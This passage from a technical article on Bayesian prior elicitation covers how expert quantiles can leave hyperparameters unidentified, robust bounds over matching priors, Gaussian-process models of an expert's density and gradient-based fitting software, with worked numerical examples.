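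Now suppose the pupil gets 70. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for θ is proportional to

exp(−(70 − θ)² / 2σ²) × exp(−(θ − 50)² / 2τ²)

This is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

(70 − θ) / σ² = (θ − 50) / τ²

and solving for θ gives

posterior mean = 50 + 20 × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The denominator is 100 for every pair on the quarter circle, but the numerator can be anything from 0 to 100. Three of the pairs show how much this matters:

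| τ | σ | Share of variance due to θ | Posterior mean of θ after y = 70 | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.36 | 57.2 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.64 | 62.8 | 4.8 |
| 9.8 | 1.99 | 0.96 | 69.2 | 1.95 |

The priors with τ = 6 and τ = 9.8 give identical predictions for a single mark, but lead to very different conclusions about the school once that mark is known. If τ = 6, pupils at the same school differ a lot, so one good mark is weak evidence about the school's average, and the 95% posterior interval for that average runs from 47.8 to 66.6. If τ = 9.8, pupils barely differ, so the same mark gives a close estimate of the school's average, and the interval runs from 65.4 to 73.0, hardly overlapping the first.

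It is natural to respond by asking the inspector for more quantiles. But for any probability p, the quantile of y is

50 + z(p) × √(τ² + σ²)

where z(p) is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, such as 1.645 for 95%. Only the sum of the variances appears in this formula. If the inspector described her entire distribution for the pupil's mark without any error, the analyst would still not know whether τ was 6 or 9.8.

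The inspector's uncertainty about y has two parts. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part due to random variation, which no amount of data removes. In the example, τ measures the epistemic part and σ the aleatoric part. With τ = 6 and σ = 8, marks from 100 pupils would reduce the standard deviation for the school's average from 6 to about 0.8, but the standard deviation for the next pupil's mark would still be just over 8.

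According to Bockting, questions about outcomes typically leave the hyperparameters unidentified because the answers don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Manderson and Goudie (2024), in *Translating predictive distributions into informative priors*, call models with additive noise, like this one, a particularly challenging case.

Some questions about outcomes avoid this defect. In the earlier drug-trial example, the expert's range for the number of responders also mixed chance variation with uncertainty about the response rate, but the analyst can subtract the chance variation. If the average rate is 0.35 and the number of responders has a standard deviation of 5, only one beta prior fits, because the rate determines the chance variation in a yes-or-no model. In the school model, σ is a separate number that the analyst also has to find.

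### When the difference matters

If the pupil had scored 50 instead of 70, the posterior mean would have been 50 for every pair on the quarter circle. If 100 pupils had averaged 70, all three priors in the table would have put the posterior mean within half a point of 70. The 12-point gap occurs only when the observation is surprising and there are very few data.

*The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) shows that a seemingly large sample can be too weak to override the prior. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a uniform prior, the best estimate of the true difference is 8 points. With a normal prior centred on zero, it falls to 0.2 points if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 points,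 and to 0.007 points if it is 0.1 points. The sex ratio at birth is very stable, so the small estimates are far more believable.

The answer here depends on the width of the prior, which the inspector's quantiles left open. An analyst can't dismiss the problem just because the sample runs into the thousands, since whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of the effect.

### Questions that separate knowledge from noise

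One different question is enough to find τ and σ in the school example. The analyst could ask what share of the variance in pupils' marks comes from differences between schools. This share is

R² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the inspector says 0.64, then τ² = 64 and σ² = 36. She can answer from experience if she knows how much schools differ and this school might be any one of them. The question makes less sense for a single new drug, since the expert has not seen average effects vary across a population of such drugs.

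R² alone is not enough either, because it fixes only the ratio of τ to σ. An R² of 0.64 fits both τ = 8 with σ = 6 and τ = 4 with σ = 3. Manderson and Goudie had this problem in a linear regression where the only information was a target distribution for R². In the simplest of their three priors, the standard deviation of each coefficient was proportional to that of the noise, so the noise cancelled out of R². Over ten independent runs for each of sixteen targets, their program found consistent values for the hyperparameter that controls the ratio. The two hyperparameters of the noise variance varied widely from run to run, even for targets that a more flexible prior matched very well.

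Asking about R² works when other answers supply the scale. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Simulation-based prior knowledge elicitation for parametric Bayesian models*, tested this on a simulated expert with a known prior. Their model of how often people judge previously seen statements to be true had 14 hyperparameters. The simulated expert gave quartiles for expected proportions and differences, plus a histogram for R², and the method recovered all 14 hyperparameters. Since the quartiles were for expected proportions, R² presumably supplied most of the information about the noise.

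In a more complicated model of reaction times during sleep deprivation, they asked about R² on two days but also asked directly for the mean and standard deviation of the noise parameter. They were trying to ask for as few answers as possible, so they apparently didn't think R² alone would be enough.

Many experts have never thought about shares of variance. Imagined data may suit them better. The analyst says that a pupil at the school got 70 and asks for the median mark of the next pupil from the same school. Because the noise is symmetric, a consistent expert's answer equals the posterior mean of θ:

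median for the next pupil = 50 + 20 × R²

The answer would be 57.2, 62.8 or 69.2 for the three pairs in the table. If the inspector says 60, R² is 0.5 and both standard deviations are about 7.1. Her new distribution provides a check, because its upper and lower quartiles should be 12.6 points apart if τ = 6 but only 3.8 if τ = 9.8.

An imagined mark far from 50 is better, as long as the inspector can still believe it, because errors in her answer then change R² less. An error of 2 points changes R² by 0.4 when the imagined mark is 55, but by only 0.1 when it is 70. A mark of 95 would probably make her doubt that she had understood the school or the exam.

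Answers can be biased as well as noisy, because people often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the inspector's real τ is 8, but she moves only half as far as she should and answers 56.4. The analyst would then compute an R² of 0.32 and a τ of 5.7. Imagined data identify τ, meaning that only one value fits the answer, but that value can be wrong. Asking about both R² and the next pupil would at least reveal a conflict between her answers.

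The analyst could also ask about the average mark of 25 pupils from the school. Its variance is τ² + σ²/25, because most of the variation between pupils averages out. The 95% quantile would be 60.2 if τ = 6, 63.3 if τ = 8 and 66.1 if τ = 9.8. Kadane and Winkler proposed a similar remedy in 1988. This may be the easiest of these questions for someone who is used to seeing school averages.

These questions work because each concerns several outcomes that share one θ, whereas the original quantiles concerned a single pupil. Marks from two pupils at the same school have a correlation of exactly R², and a description of one pupil's mark, however detailed, doesn't include that correlation.

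Sometimes the analyst can set the prior for the noise without the expert, because the noise is measurement error of a known size. In a model of children's growth, Manderson and Goudie fixed this prior, with a median of 1 centimetre, and looked for priors only for the remaining parameters. This is sensible for heights, but it wouldn't work for exam marks, where σ reflects real differences between pupils and the analyst may know even less about it than the inspector does.

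### Why counting the answers is not enough

A common rule of thumb is that an expert should give at least as many answers as there are hyperparameters. The inspector gave three quantiles, and the school model has three unknown numbers: the centre of the prior, τ and σ. That satisfies the rule, but the answers still don't determine τ and σ. In any normal model, the median and the 95% quantile fix the 5% quantile at 33.55. The third answer can therefore show that the normal shape is wrong, but it adds no information about τ and σ.

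Nor do questions about different kinds of pupils necessarily help. Suppose marks also depend on hours of tutoring, x, so that

y = β₀ + β₁x + noise

with independent normal priors for β₀ and β₁. If s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of those priors, the variance of a mark at a given x is

s₀² + s₁²x² + σ²

The analyst can work out s₁ by comparing the expert's answers for pupils with different amounts of tutoring, but can't separate s₀ from σ, because s₀² and σ² appear as a sum at every x. This is true even if the expert gives three quantiles at each of ten values of x, which makes thirty numbers for five unknowns (two prior means, s₀, s₁ and σ).

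The same problem arises in an example from *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*, where the prior for θ is a mixture of two normal curves with variances σ₁² and σ₂². Hartmann and colleagues note that the prior is unique only if the model is identified, but add in a footnote that this may not be an issue in practice. In the example, the distribution of outcomes depends on σ², σ₁² and σ₂² only through the sums σ² + σ₁² and σ² + σ₂². Adding 0.5 to σ² and subtracting 0.5 from each of the other two leaves both sums the same, so nothing the expert could describe would change.

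Yet they report a simulation in which six hyperparameters converge to their true values as the expert divides the outcomes into finer and finer categories. If all three variances were among the six, something other than the expert's answers must have determined them, perhaps the search's starting values. A program will still return an answer, as stated in the footnote, but that answer then depends partly on the program.

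Counting is more useful for spotting too few answers, because too few always leave something open. In another of their simulations, outcomes are yes-or-no and the expert gives one probability for each set of predictor values. They report accurate results with about 15 or more sets for priors on up to five or six parameters. But a prior on six parameters has 27 hyperparameters in their setup, which 15 probabilities can't determine. With 80 sets, the most they tried, the count at least allows a unique solution.

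A better test than counting is to change the hyperparameters and check whether any elicited statistic changes. In the school example, increasing τ while reducing σ along the quarter circle leaves every quantile of y unchanged. Formal tests of identification look for such directions in larger models, where they are often hard to guess in advance. Bockting and colleagues, in their paper on normalizing flows, simulated a regression in which the answers determined the priors for the intercept and the noise, but the priors for the two slopes varied from run to run.

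## How can the priors that fit the answers be described and bounded?

Rerunning a fitting program may find a few more priors that match an expert's answers, but it won't show how far apart the most extreme ones are. In a robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst defines the class of all priors that match the answers and calculates the smallest and largest posterior probability they give. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007), in *Uncertainty in Prior Elicitations*, instead treated the expert's density as an unknown curve and used a probability distribution to describe the forms it might take. Smooth curves get most of the probability, so extreme priors count for little.

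### The range over every matching prior

James Berger and O'Hagan worked through an example in *Ranges of Posterior Probabilities for Unimodal Priors with Specified Quantiles* (1988). An engineer is uncertain about θ, the average lifetime of a type of engine, and gives a probability for each of six intervals. The data then have the likelihood

θ⁻² × exp(−4500 / θ)

Two engines would produce this likelihood if their lifetimes followed an exponential distribution with mean θ and added up to 4,500. It peaks at θ = 2,250 and falls towards zero for very small and very large θ.

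Let A be an event such as "the average lifetime is under 1,000". Multiply the likelihood by the prior, and write N_A for the integral of the product over values inside A and N_B for the integral over values outside it. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | y) = N_A / (N_A + N_B)

This is largest when N_A is as large, and N_B as small, as the answers allow. The engineer fixed the total probability of each interval but not where in the interval it lies. For every interval inside A, the extreme prior therefore puts all the probability at the point where the likelihood is highest. For every interval outside A, it puts all the probability where the likelihood is lowest. If interval i has probability p_i, and the likelihood within it runs from min_i to max_i, then

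largest P(A | y) = Σ_in p_i max_i / (Σ_in p_i max_i + Σ_out p_i min_i)

Swapping max and min gives the smallest value. Here are the results for each of the engineer's intervals, with the likelihoods multiplied by a billion to make them readable:

| Average lifetime | Prior probability | Lowest likelihood | Highest likelihood | Posterior range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0.15 | 0 | 11.1 | 0 to 0.111 |
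| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.15 | 11.1 | 26.3 | 0.087 to 0.254 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 0.20 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 0.235 to 0.391 |
| 3,000 to 4,000 | 0.20 | 20.3 | 24.8 | 0.198 to 0.350 |
| 4,000 to 5,000 | 0.16 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 0.125 to 0.233 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.14 | 0 | 16.3 | 0 to 0.146 |

In the first row, the largest contribution from lifetimes under 1,000 is 0.15 × 11.1, or about 1.67. The smallest contributions from the other five intervals add up to about 13.29. The upper limit is therefore 1.67 / (1.67 + 13.29), or 0.111. The lower limit is zero because all 0.15 of the prior probability can lie next to θ = 0, where the likelihood falls to zero.

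The last two prior probabilities are in some doubt. Oakley and O'Hagan's later paper gives both as 0.15, but the upper limit in the first row would then be 0.113, not the published 0.111. Using 0.16 and 0.14 gives the published limit.

The calculation is this easy because the analyst can treat each interval separately. Betrò, Bodini and Guglielmi (2006), in *Generalized moment theory and Bayesian robustness analysis for hierarchical mixture models*, consider a wider range of answers, including upper and lower bounds on quantiles, and statements about the average or distribution of observable outcomes. A posterior probability is a ratio of two integrals over the prior, which is awkward to maximise, so they rescale the prior to make the denominator equal one. The numerator is linear in the rescaled prior, so maximising it is a linear programme (the maximisation of a linear function subject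 to linear constraints). If a maximum exists and the expert has supplied m constraints, some prior concentrated on at most m + 1 points reaches it.

### Extreme priors that nobody holds

The prior that gives the 0.111 puts 30% of the probability at or just below an average lifetime of exactly 1,000 and another 14% on average lifetimes tending to infinity. The engineer wouldn't recognise it as a description of their beliefs. It is also specific to one data set and one question, since different data or a different event would move these concentrations of probability elsewhere.

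The engineer's ranges are still somewhat useful, because 71% of the prior probability is in the four middle intervals, where the likelihood can't get close to zero. Ranges are much less useful in other examples. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, consider an expert who assigns probability 1/4 to θ being below −0.954, 1/2 to it being between −0.954 and 0.954, and 1/4 to it being above 0.954. The analyst then observes θ with normal noise of standard deviation 1 and wants the posterior probability that θ is at most zero.

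This event covers only part of the middle interval. Their formula puts all of that interval's probability inside the event for the upper limit, and all of it outside for the lower one. So the middle half of the prior probability can sit just below zero while the top quarter moves towards infinity, where the likelihood approaches zero. Almost all the remaining posterior weight is then below zero, so the event's posterior probability approaches 1. The mirror image of this prior takes it towards 0. If every matching prior is allowed, the range is therefore 0 to 1 whatever the observation was.

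Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, attribute such failures to calculating the bounds after seeing the data. The search can then settle on priors under which those data were extremely improbable. They describe the result as an extreme form of dilation, in which a range of probabilities widens after new evidence arrives.

The repair costs from earlier have the same problem even before any data arrive. With the expert's quartiles of 1 and 2.7 and median of 1.7, the smallest possible mean (in thousands of pounds) comes from pushing each quarter of the probability to the bottom of its interval:

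(0 + 1 + 1.7 + 2.7) / 4 = 1.35

The mean has no upper limit, because values in the top quarter can be arbitrarily high. Even if the insurer knows that no repair costs more than £20,000, the upper limit on the mean is £6,350, nearly five times the lower limit.

Still, the bounds are guaranteed, which few other methods can offer. If the range is narrow enough, the analyst can stop asking questions, because no prior that matches the answers would change the conclusion. A wide range is harder to interpret, because the expert's answers may be too weak, or the width may come entirely from priors that the expert would immediately reject.

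### Ruling out some of the shapes

One remedy is to ask about the shape of the density. Most people who think lifetimes around 3,000 are the most likely will also agree that the density is unimodal, meaning that it falls steadily on both sides of its peak. When Berger and O'Hagan added this condition and a cap on the density's height, the range for the probability of a lifetime under 1,000 shrank from 0–0.111 to 0.020–0.023.

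Unimodality accounts for nearly all of this, since it gives the same range to three decimal places without the cap. The engineer gave the same probability, 0.15, to the first two intervals, which are equally wide, and a higher probability to the third. The density must therefore peak at 2,000 or later and can't fall before then. A density that never falls can have the same average over two neighbouring intervals only if it is flat across both, so the prior is fixed below 2,000. The little uncertainty that remains comes from the prior's shape above 2,000.

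Unimodality helps much less at the other end, where the range for lifetimes over 5,000 shrinks only from 0–0.146 to 0–0.114. A density that keeps falling can still spread its last 14% of probability over a very long stretch of values, where the likelihood is practically zero. Unimodality also leaves the insurer's mean unbounded. But it requires only one yes-or-no question, and in the engineer's case it helps more than several extra quantiles would.

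Another remedy is to keep a fitted prior and allow a limited amount of error in it. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, study priors of the form

π = (1 − ε) π₀ + ε q

Here π₀ is the fitted prior, q is any contamination from some class, and ε is the share of the prior that the analyst thinks could be wrong. If q ranges over all priors that match the answers, then ε = 1 gives all of those priors and ε = 0 gives only π₀.

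Moreno and colleagues let ε differ from one interval to the next, since people usually know less about the tails than about the middle. They suggest values from about 0.1 in the middle to 0.4 in the tails. In their example, π₀ is a normal distribution with variance 2, which has the stated quartiles. Contamination in the tails matters less here than contamination in the middle. After an observation of 1, contaminating only the middle interval by 20% gives a range 0.14 wide for the probability that θ is at most zero, while contaminating only the two tails by 50% gives a range 0.09 wide.

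The analyst can use this to decide where to put the next question. As long as the middle interval keeps its 20% contamination, the range can't get narrower than 0.14, even if the expert supplies infinitely many further quantiles in the tails. Adding a single quantile at zero, with half the probability on each side, reduces the range to 0.08 with 20% contamination everywhere. For an insurer worried about repairs above £10,000, it would probably be better to ask about the upper tail. However, as Moreno and colleagues acknowledge, the best place for the new question depends on the data, so the analyst has to elicit more of the prior after seeing the data. An expert who has also seen the data might let them influence the answer.

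Analysts can also keep the prior to one standard shape and let its hyperparameters vary. Picard and Vander Wiel (2017), in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions*, did this for 25 tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which a 2.5 kg anvil fell on detonators from heights of 45 to 90 cm. The detonators had to go off in fewer than one in a million drops from 5 cm. The scientist in charge expected half the detonators to go off at 70 cm, give or take a factor of 1.2, and also gave a judgement about the height at which 10% would. A single prior fitted to those judgements gave a posterior probability of 0.452161 that the detonator met the requirement, which Picard and Vander Wiel printed to six decimals to show how misleading the precision was.

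Under the single prior, the 50% height has a 0.159 probability of being below 70/1.2 cm and a 0.841 probability of being below 70 × 1.2 cm. They then built a family by accepting any lognormal prior for which the first probability was between 0.05 and 0.25 and the second between 0.75 and 0.95. They treated the prior for the 10% height similarly, but with beta distributions.

As they point out, two nearly identical priors can fall on opposite sides of the family's boundary, and nobody believes in a boundary that sharp. The calculation still needs one, because the upper and lower probabilities depend on which priors the family includes. The fixed shapes of the priors seem at least as worrying. Every prior for the 50% height in this family is lognormal, so the family leaves out the kind of disagreement that made the three repair-cost curves so different in the tail.

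### Bands around a fitted prior

A band class also starts from a fitted prior, but allows any shape that stays close enough to it. DeRoberts and Hartigan, in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, place the prior between a lower and an upper measure, and show that Bayes' rule turns these into a similar pair of bounds for the posterior. In the simplest version, the prior density lies between π₀ and kπ₀ everywhere, before rescaling to a total of one. Whatever the data, the posterior odds of any event can then differ from those under π₀ by at most a factor of k in either direction, so the range of posterior probabilities cannot widen to 0 to 1. For example, if π₀ gives an event a posterior probability of 1/2 and k is 2, the range is 1/3 to 2/3.

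A drawback of the band is that all its members must have much the same tails as π₀. A Cauchy distribution and a normal distribution can both have a median of 0 and quartiles of −1 and 1. At θ = 10, however, the Cauchy density is about 90 million times the normal density, and the ratio grows without limit farther into the tails, so no value of k is large enough to put both in the same band.

Distorted bands, which Arias-Nicolás, Ruggeri and Suárez-Llorens introduced in 2016, work on cumulative probabilities instead. Let F(θ) be the probability that the fitted prior puts at or below θ. A distortion function h rises from h(0) = 0 to h(1) = 1, and h(F(θ)) is the cumulative distribution of a new prior. By the chain rule, the new density is

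h′(F(θ)) × π₀(θ)

If h curves upwards, h′ rises with θ, so the new prior shifts weight towards larger values. If h curves downwards, the new prior shifts weight towards smaller values. The analyst picks one function of each kind, which gives an upper and a lower prior. A prior is in the band if the ratio of its density to the lower prior's, and the ratio of the upper prior's density to its own, never fall as θ rises.

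Bayes' rule preserves this order because it multiplies all the densities by the same likelihood, which cancels out of their ratios. The analyst therefore needs to calculate only two posteriors to bound the posterior mean, and the probability of exceeding any given value, for every prior in the band.

Suppose an expert who knows nothing about a response rate has a flat prior, and the analyst uses F² and 1 − (1 − F)² as the distorted versions. These are beta distributions with (α, β) equal to (2, 1) and (1, 2). After 18 responses in 40 patients, the posteriors are beta distributions with parameters (20, 23) and (19, 24), and their means are 0.465 and 0.442. Every prior in the band gives a posterior mean between those figures, even though the two outer priors are far apart, with medians of 0.71 and 0.29.

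Those medians also show the drawback, which is that most of the priors in the band contradict the expert's stated median of 0.50. This is a fault if the answers were exact, but might be an advantage if they were rough. The analyst could use a power smaller than 2. A power of 1.15, for instance, lets the probability below the stated median vary from 0.45 to 0.55, which is a believable error for someone asked to split the range into two equally likely halves.

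*Duality between Approximate Bayesian Methods and Prior Robustness* (2020) suggests another way to judge how wide a class of priors should be, by translating errors in the prior into errors in the data. It does this for a normal model with n observations, a noise standard deviation σ and a prior standard deviation s. Changing the average observation by some amount moves the posterior mean exactly as much as changing the prior mean by n s²/σ² times that amount. For the school inspector with a prior standard deviation of 8 and a noise standard deviation of 6, a 2-point error in one pupil's mark moves the posterior mean as much as a 3.6-point error in the prior mean. There is little reason to worry about that error in the prior mean if nobody would worry about a 2-point error in the mark.

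### A probability distribution over curves

All the classes so far treat their members alike, so a spiky prior just inside the edge counts as much as a smooth one in the middle. Oakley and O'Hagan give the members different weights. The analyst treats the expert's answers as data, as in the external approach of Lindley and colleagues, but the unknown is the expert's entire density f.

The analyst's beliefs about f take the form of a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions, under which the heights of the curve at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues, in *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*, set out the model with a normal curve g as the starting guess. If g has mean m and variance v, then

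E[f(θ)] = g(θ)

Cov[f(θ), f(φ)] = σ² g(θ) g(φ) c(θ, φ)

c(θ, φ) = exp(−(θ − φ)² / 2vb)

Setting φ equal to θ shows that the standard deviation of f(θ) is σ g(θ). If σ is 0.2, the analyst expects the density to be within about 20% of g at a typical point. The number b controls smoothness. If b is 1, the departures from g at two points one standard deviation (√v) apart have a correlation of 0.61. If b is 0.25, the correlation is 0.14, so the curve can wiggle much more between them.

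The expert's answers are probabilities of intervals, which are areas under f. Areas under a Gaussian process also have normal distributions, so the update has an exact formula. For a single answer D, where g alone would have implied H, it is

E[f(θ) | D] = g(θ) + Cov(f(θ), D) / Var(D) × (D − H)

Suppose g puts 40% of the probability below some value, and the expert says 50%. The formula raises the estimated density where f(θ) is most closely tied to the answer, which is mainly below that value. The analyst also treats the total area being one as another answer, so the curve has to come down elsewhere. The same logic applies to several answers, with a covariance matrix in place of Var(D).

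The analyst doesn't know m, v, b or σ either, so they get prior distributions too. A computer draws values of these hyperparameters from their posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard simulation method, and then draws a whole curve for each set of values. Curves drawn from a Gaussian process can dip below zero, which a density can't do, so the program discards any that do. The average of the remaining curves is the best estimate of the expert's density, and their spread shows how much uncertainty about it remains after the expert's answers.

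Discarding curves can take a lot of computing time. In *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley (2007) reduced this time by adding judgements about the sign of the density at chosen points. They also used the value the expert considered most likely. The slope of the density is zero at a smooth peak, and the slope of a Gaussian process is also normally distributed, so the analyst can enter this answer like any other.

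Each curve has its own mean, so the method also gives a range for the mean. For the repair costs, Oakley and O'Hagan's 99% interval is 1.91 to 2.83, which contains the means of all three fitted curves. This is still wide, but far more useful to the insurer than a lower limit of 1.35 and no upper limit.

### When the answers themselves are rough

The formula above takes the expert's 50% at face value. But an expert may be sure that a probability is below 0.45 and still be unable to say whether it is closer to 0.1 or 0.2. Daneshkhah and colleagues write each stated probability as the expert's true probability plus an error:

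stated probability = true probability + error

This adds reporting error to a model that otherwise covers only incomplete questioning. If the error is normal, its variance simply adds to Var(D) in the update. Suppose the starting model puts an interval's probability at 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the expert says 0.50, with an error whose standard deviation is 0.03. The answer gets a weight of

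0.06² / (0.06² + 0.03²) = 0.8

so the estimate moves to 0.48 instead of all the way to 0.50. The remaining standard deviation is about 0.03. Without the error it would have been zero, because the expert's answer would have settled the matter.

A uniform error suits rounding better. Daneshkhah and colleagues use it for the "trial roulette" method, in which the expert places gaming chips in bins, much like the adhesive dots in the warfarin exercise. With 20 chips, a bin's probability may be off by up to 2.5 percentage points either way. The errors must add up to zero because the chips together make up the whole distribution.

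The number of chips can determine what the analyst learns about the tail. The inverse gamma curve gives a 2.9% chance of a repair above £10,000. With 20 chips, an expert whose belief matched that curve would, after rounding, put one chip in the bin for such repairs, while an expert whose belief matched the gamma curve would leave it empty. With 10 chips, both experts would leave it empty.

Additive errors fit small probabilities badly. An error of 0.03 hardly matters for a probability of 0.50, but it is three times as large as a probability of 0.01. Pitcan uses a multiplicative error instead. The expert gives examples of possible values and rates how plausible each one is, and the error is proportional to the height of the density. This seems more natural for tails, but it assumes that the expert's ratings are on the same scale as a density, which people may find hard to judge.

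None of these models corrects a bias that pushes the answers in a consistent direction. Falconer and colleagues describe one such bias, called range frequency, in which people spread their probability too evenly over whatever categories they are shown. The engineer's six probabilities, all between 0.14 and 0.20, could reflect an honest opinion or this bias. If they reflect the bias, dividing the same scale into different intervals would have produced a different prior. A model that assumes errors centred on zero wouldn't reveal the problem.

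### How much the Gaussian process takes for granted

The interval from 1.91 to 2.83 is much narrower than the robust bounds because the analyst has assumed a lot about the curve. Some of these assumptions are harmless, since hardly anyone's beliefs have spikes at exactly 1,000. But the analyst can learn very little from three or four answers about how smooth an expert's density is. Much of the narrowing therefore comes from the priors for b and σ.

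The prior for σ can cause trouble when a normal curve fits the expert's answers exactly, as it can for any median and two symmetric quartiles, whatever the expert's density looks like elsewhere. Oakley and O'Hagan used a very vague prior for σ², under which the estimate of σ² depends on how far the answers are from g. An exact fit makes that estimate zero, which amounts to near certainty that the expert's density is normal. Daneshkhah and colleagues warn that the results may be sensitive to this choice and use a more definite prior instead. This keeps the estimate from falling to zero, but the analyst must then decide how large a departure from normality to expect, with almost no information from the answers.

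The tails are a more serious weakness. The model's uncertainty about f(θ) is proportional to g(θ), so where g is tiny the analyst is practically certain that f is tiny too. If g is the normal curve with quartiles of −1 and 1, and σ is around 1, then at θ = 10 the density of the Cauchy curve with the same quartiles is tens of millions of standard deviations from the model's mean. Yet the two priors lead to different conclusions even with ordinary data. After an observation of 4.5 with a noise standard deviation of 1, the posterior mean is 3.1 under the normal and 4.1 under the Cauchy. Gosling and colleagues built their version of the method for heavy-tailed priors, and Daneshkhah and colleagues mention a Student-t curve as an alternative to the normal for g. The analyst still has to choose between the normal and the Student-t, much as in ordinary curve fitting.

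It makes sense to start with the robust bounds, because if they are narrow enough to support a conclusion, the analyst doesn't need to assume anything about smoothness. If they are too wide, the Gaussian process gives a reasonable picture of the middle of the distribution. If the conclusion depends on the tail, it would be better to try several forms of g or to ask the expert about the tail directly.

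### Several unknowns at once

The family grows quickly when the analyst needs a joint prior for several parameters. Suppose an expert gives a median for each of two parameters. The probability that both exceed their medians is 0.25 if the parameters are independent, but any value from 0 to 0.5 is consistent with the expert's answers. Knowing the full distribution of each parameter separately would not narrow this range.

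Moala and O'Hagan extended the nonparametric approach to joint priors. They note that many existing methods require the expert to state variances and correlations, which people find difficult, or assume that the parameters are independent. Their method avoids a fixed parametric form, but a smooth surface over two or more dimensions can vary in far more ways than a curve, so the result depends even more on the analyst's assumptions about smoothness. Distortion classes have also been extended to several parameters. *On a New Class of Multivariate Prior Distributions* (2021), cited in *Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024), develops such a class and applies it to reliability.

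## How are fitting priors found when the expert speaks only about observable outcomes?

The bounds and random curves described so far start from answers about the unknown quantity itself. If the expert can describe only outcomes, such as exam marks or survival times, the analyst has to use the model to work backwards from those outcomes to a prior. Adjusting the prior by hand until its simulated outcomes match the expert's answers is impractical in a complex model, so analysts use a program to search for a match. This works well for finding one fitting prior, but much less well for showing which features of that prior came from the expert.

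### Guess, simulate, compare, adjust

Bockting and colleagues first built such a search for priors of a standard shape and later extended it to flexible ones. Their software package, elicito, works as follows:

1. The analyst specifies the model and the form of the prior, and the program picks starting values for the hyperparameters, λ.
2. The program draws many parameter values from the prior.
3. For each draw, it simulates outcomes from the model.
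4. From these outcomes it computes the same statistics that the expert gave, for example quartiles.
5. It measures the mismatch between the two sets of statistics. This is the loss.
6. It changes λ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, and goes back to step 2.

The loss is a weighted sum with one term for each group of answers:

L(λ) = Σ w_m D_m(t_m(λ), t̂_m)

Here t̂_m is what the expert said, t_m(λ) is what the current prior implies, D_m measures the distance between them, and w_m is a weight. Step 6 is called gradient descent. With a small step size δ, it reads

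new λ = λ − δ × ∂L/∂λ

For example, the school inspector's answers implied that a pupil's mark has a standard deviation of 10, so the loss can be the squared difference between 10 and the model's standard deviation, √(τ² + σ²). Starting from τ = 3 and σ = 4, the model's standard deviation is 5 and the loss is 25. The derivatives of the loss with respect to τ and σ are −6 and −8, so a step size of 0.1 gives τ = 3.6 and σ = 4.8, and the loss falls to 16. The next step gives τ = 4.08 and σ = 5.44, with a loss of about 10.2. With more steps, τ and σ approach 6 and 8, where the loss is zero.

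The ratio of τ to σ stays at 3 to 4 throughout the search because each derivative is proportional to its hyperparameter, so both grow by the same percentage at each step. A search that started from τ = 4 and σ = 3 would end at 8 and 6. After a pupil scores 70, the estimate of the school's average is 57.2 under the first search's prior and 62.8 under the second's. The inspector's answers don't affect which of these priors the program returns.

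By default, elicito uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent that makes the steps for different hyperparameters more nearly equal. Starting from 3 and 4, equal steps would lead to about 6.6 and 7.6, a third answer from the same expert that is no better supported than the other two. The program can also try several random starting points (32 in one example) and continue from the one with the lowest loss. This avoids very bad starts, but in the school model a low loss only means that τ² + σ² is near 100.

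In step 6, the program must calculate how the simulated outcomes would have changed under slightly different hyperparameters. To do this, it separates the randomness from the hyperparameters. A simulated mark, for example, can be written as 50 + τz₁ + σz₂, where z₁ and z₂ are draws from a standard normal distribution. If the draws stay fixed, raising τ by 0.1 changes the mark by 0.1 × z₁. Counts are harder because they change in whole steps, such as from 11 to 12 patients responding, so elicito uses a continuous approximation for them.

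### Measuring the mismatch

For most answers, Bockting and colleagues measure the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of numbers through the distances between their members. In the version they use, its square is

2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

Suppose the expert's lower quartile, median and upper quartile for a mark are 43, 50 and 57, and the model's are 40, 50 and 60. The average distance between one of the expert's numbers and one of the model's is 8.22. The average distance within each set, counting each number's zero distance to itself, is 6.22 for the expert and 8.89 for the model. The squared discrepancy is 2 × 8.22 − 6.22 − 8.89, or about 1.33. It would be zero if the two sets were identical.

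A simpler choice is the sum of squared differences between matching numbers, which would be 18 here. Squaring makes one badly missed answer dominate the total, whereas the maximum mean discrepancy grows roughly in proportion to the miss. The maximum mean discrepancy can also compare whole histograms, but it takes more computing time because the number of distances grows with the square of the number of points.

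The weights matter less when some prior matches every answer exactly, because that prior's loss is zero whatever the weights are. If no prior can match every answer, because the answers conflict or the chosen shape is too rigid, the weights determine which answers the fitted prior gets wrong. The analyst normally sets the weights by hand, so a published analysis should report them.

Bockting and Bürkner demonstrate the software on outcomes in three groups. The average is β₀ in the first group, β₀ + β₁ in the second and β₀ + β₂ in the third, and individuals vary around it with standard deviation σ. Normal priors for the three β's and a half-normal prior for σ make seven hyperparameters. Their invented expert gives these answers:

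| Target quantity | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome in group 1 | 0.64 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Outcome in group 2 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 2.07 |
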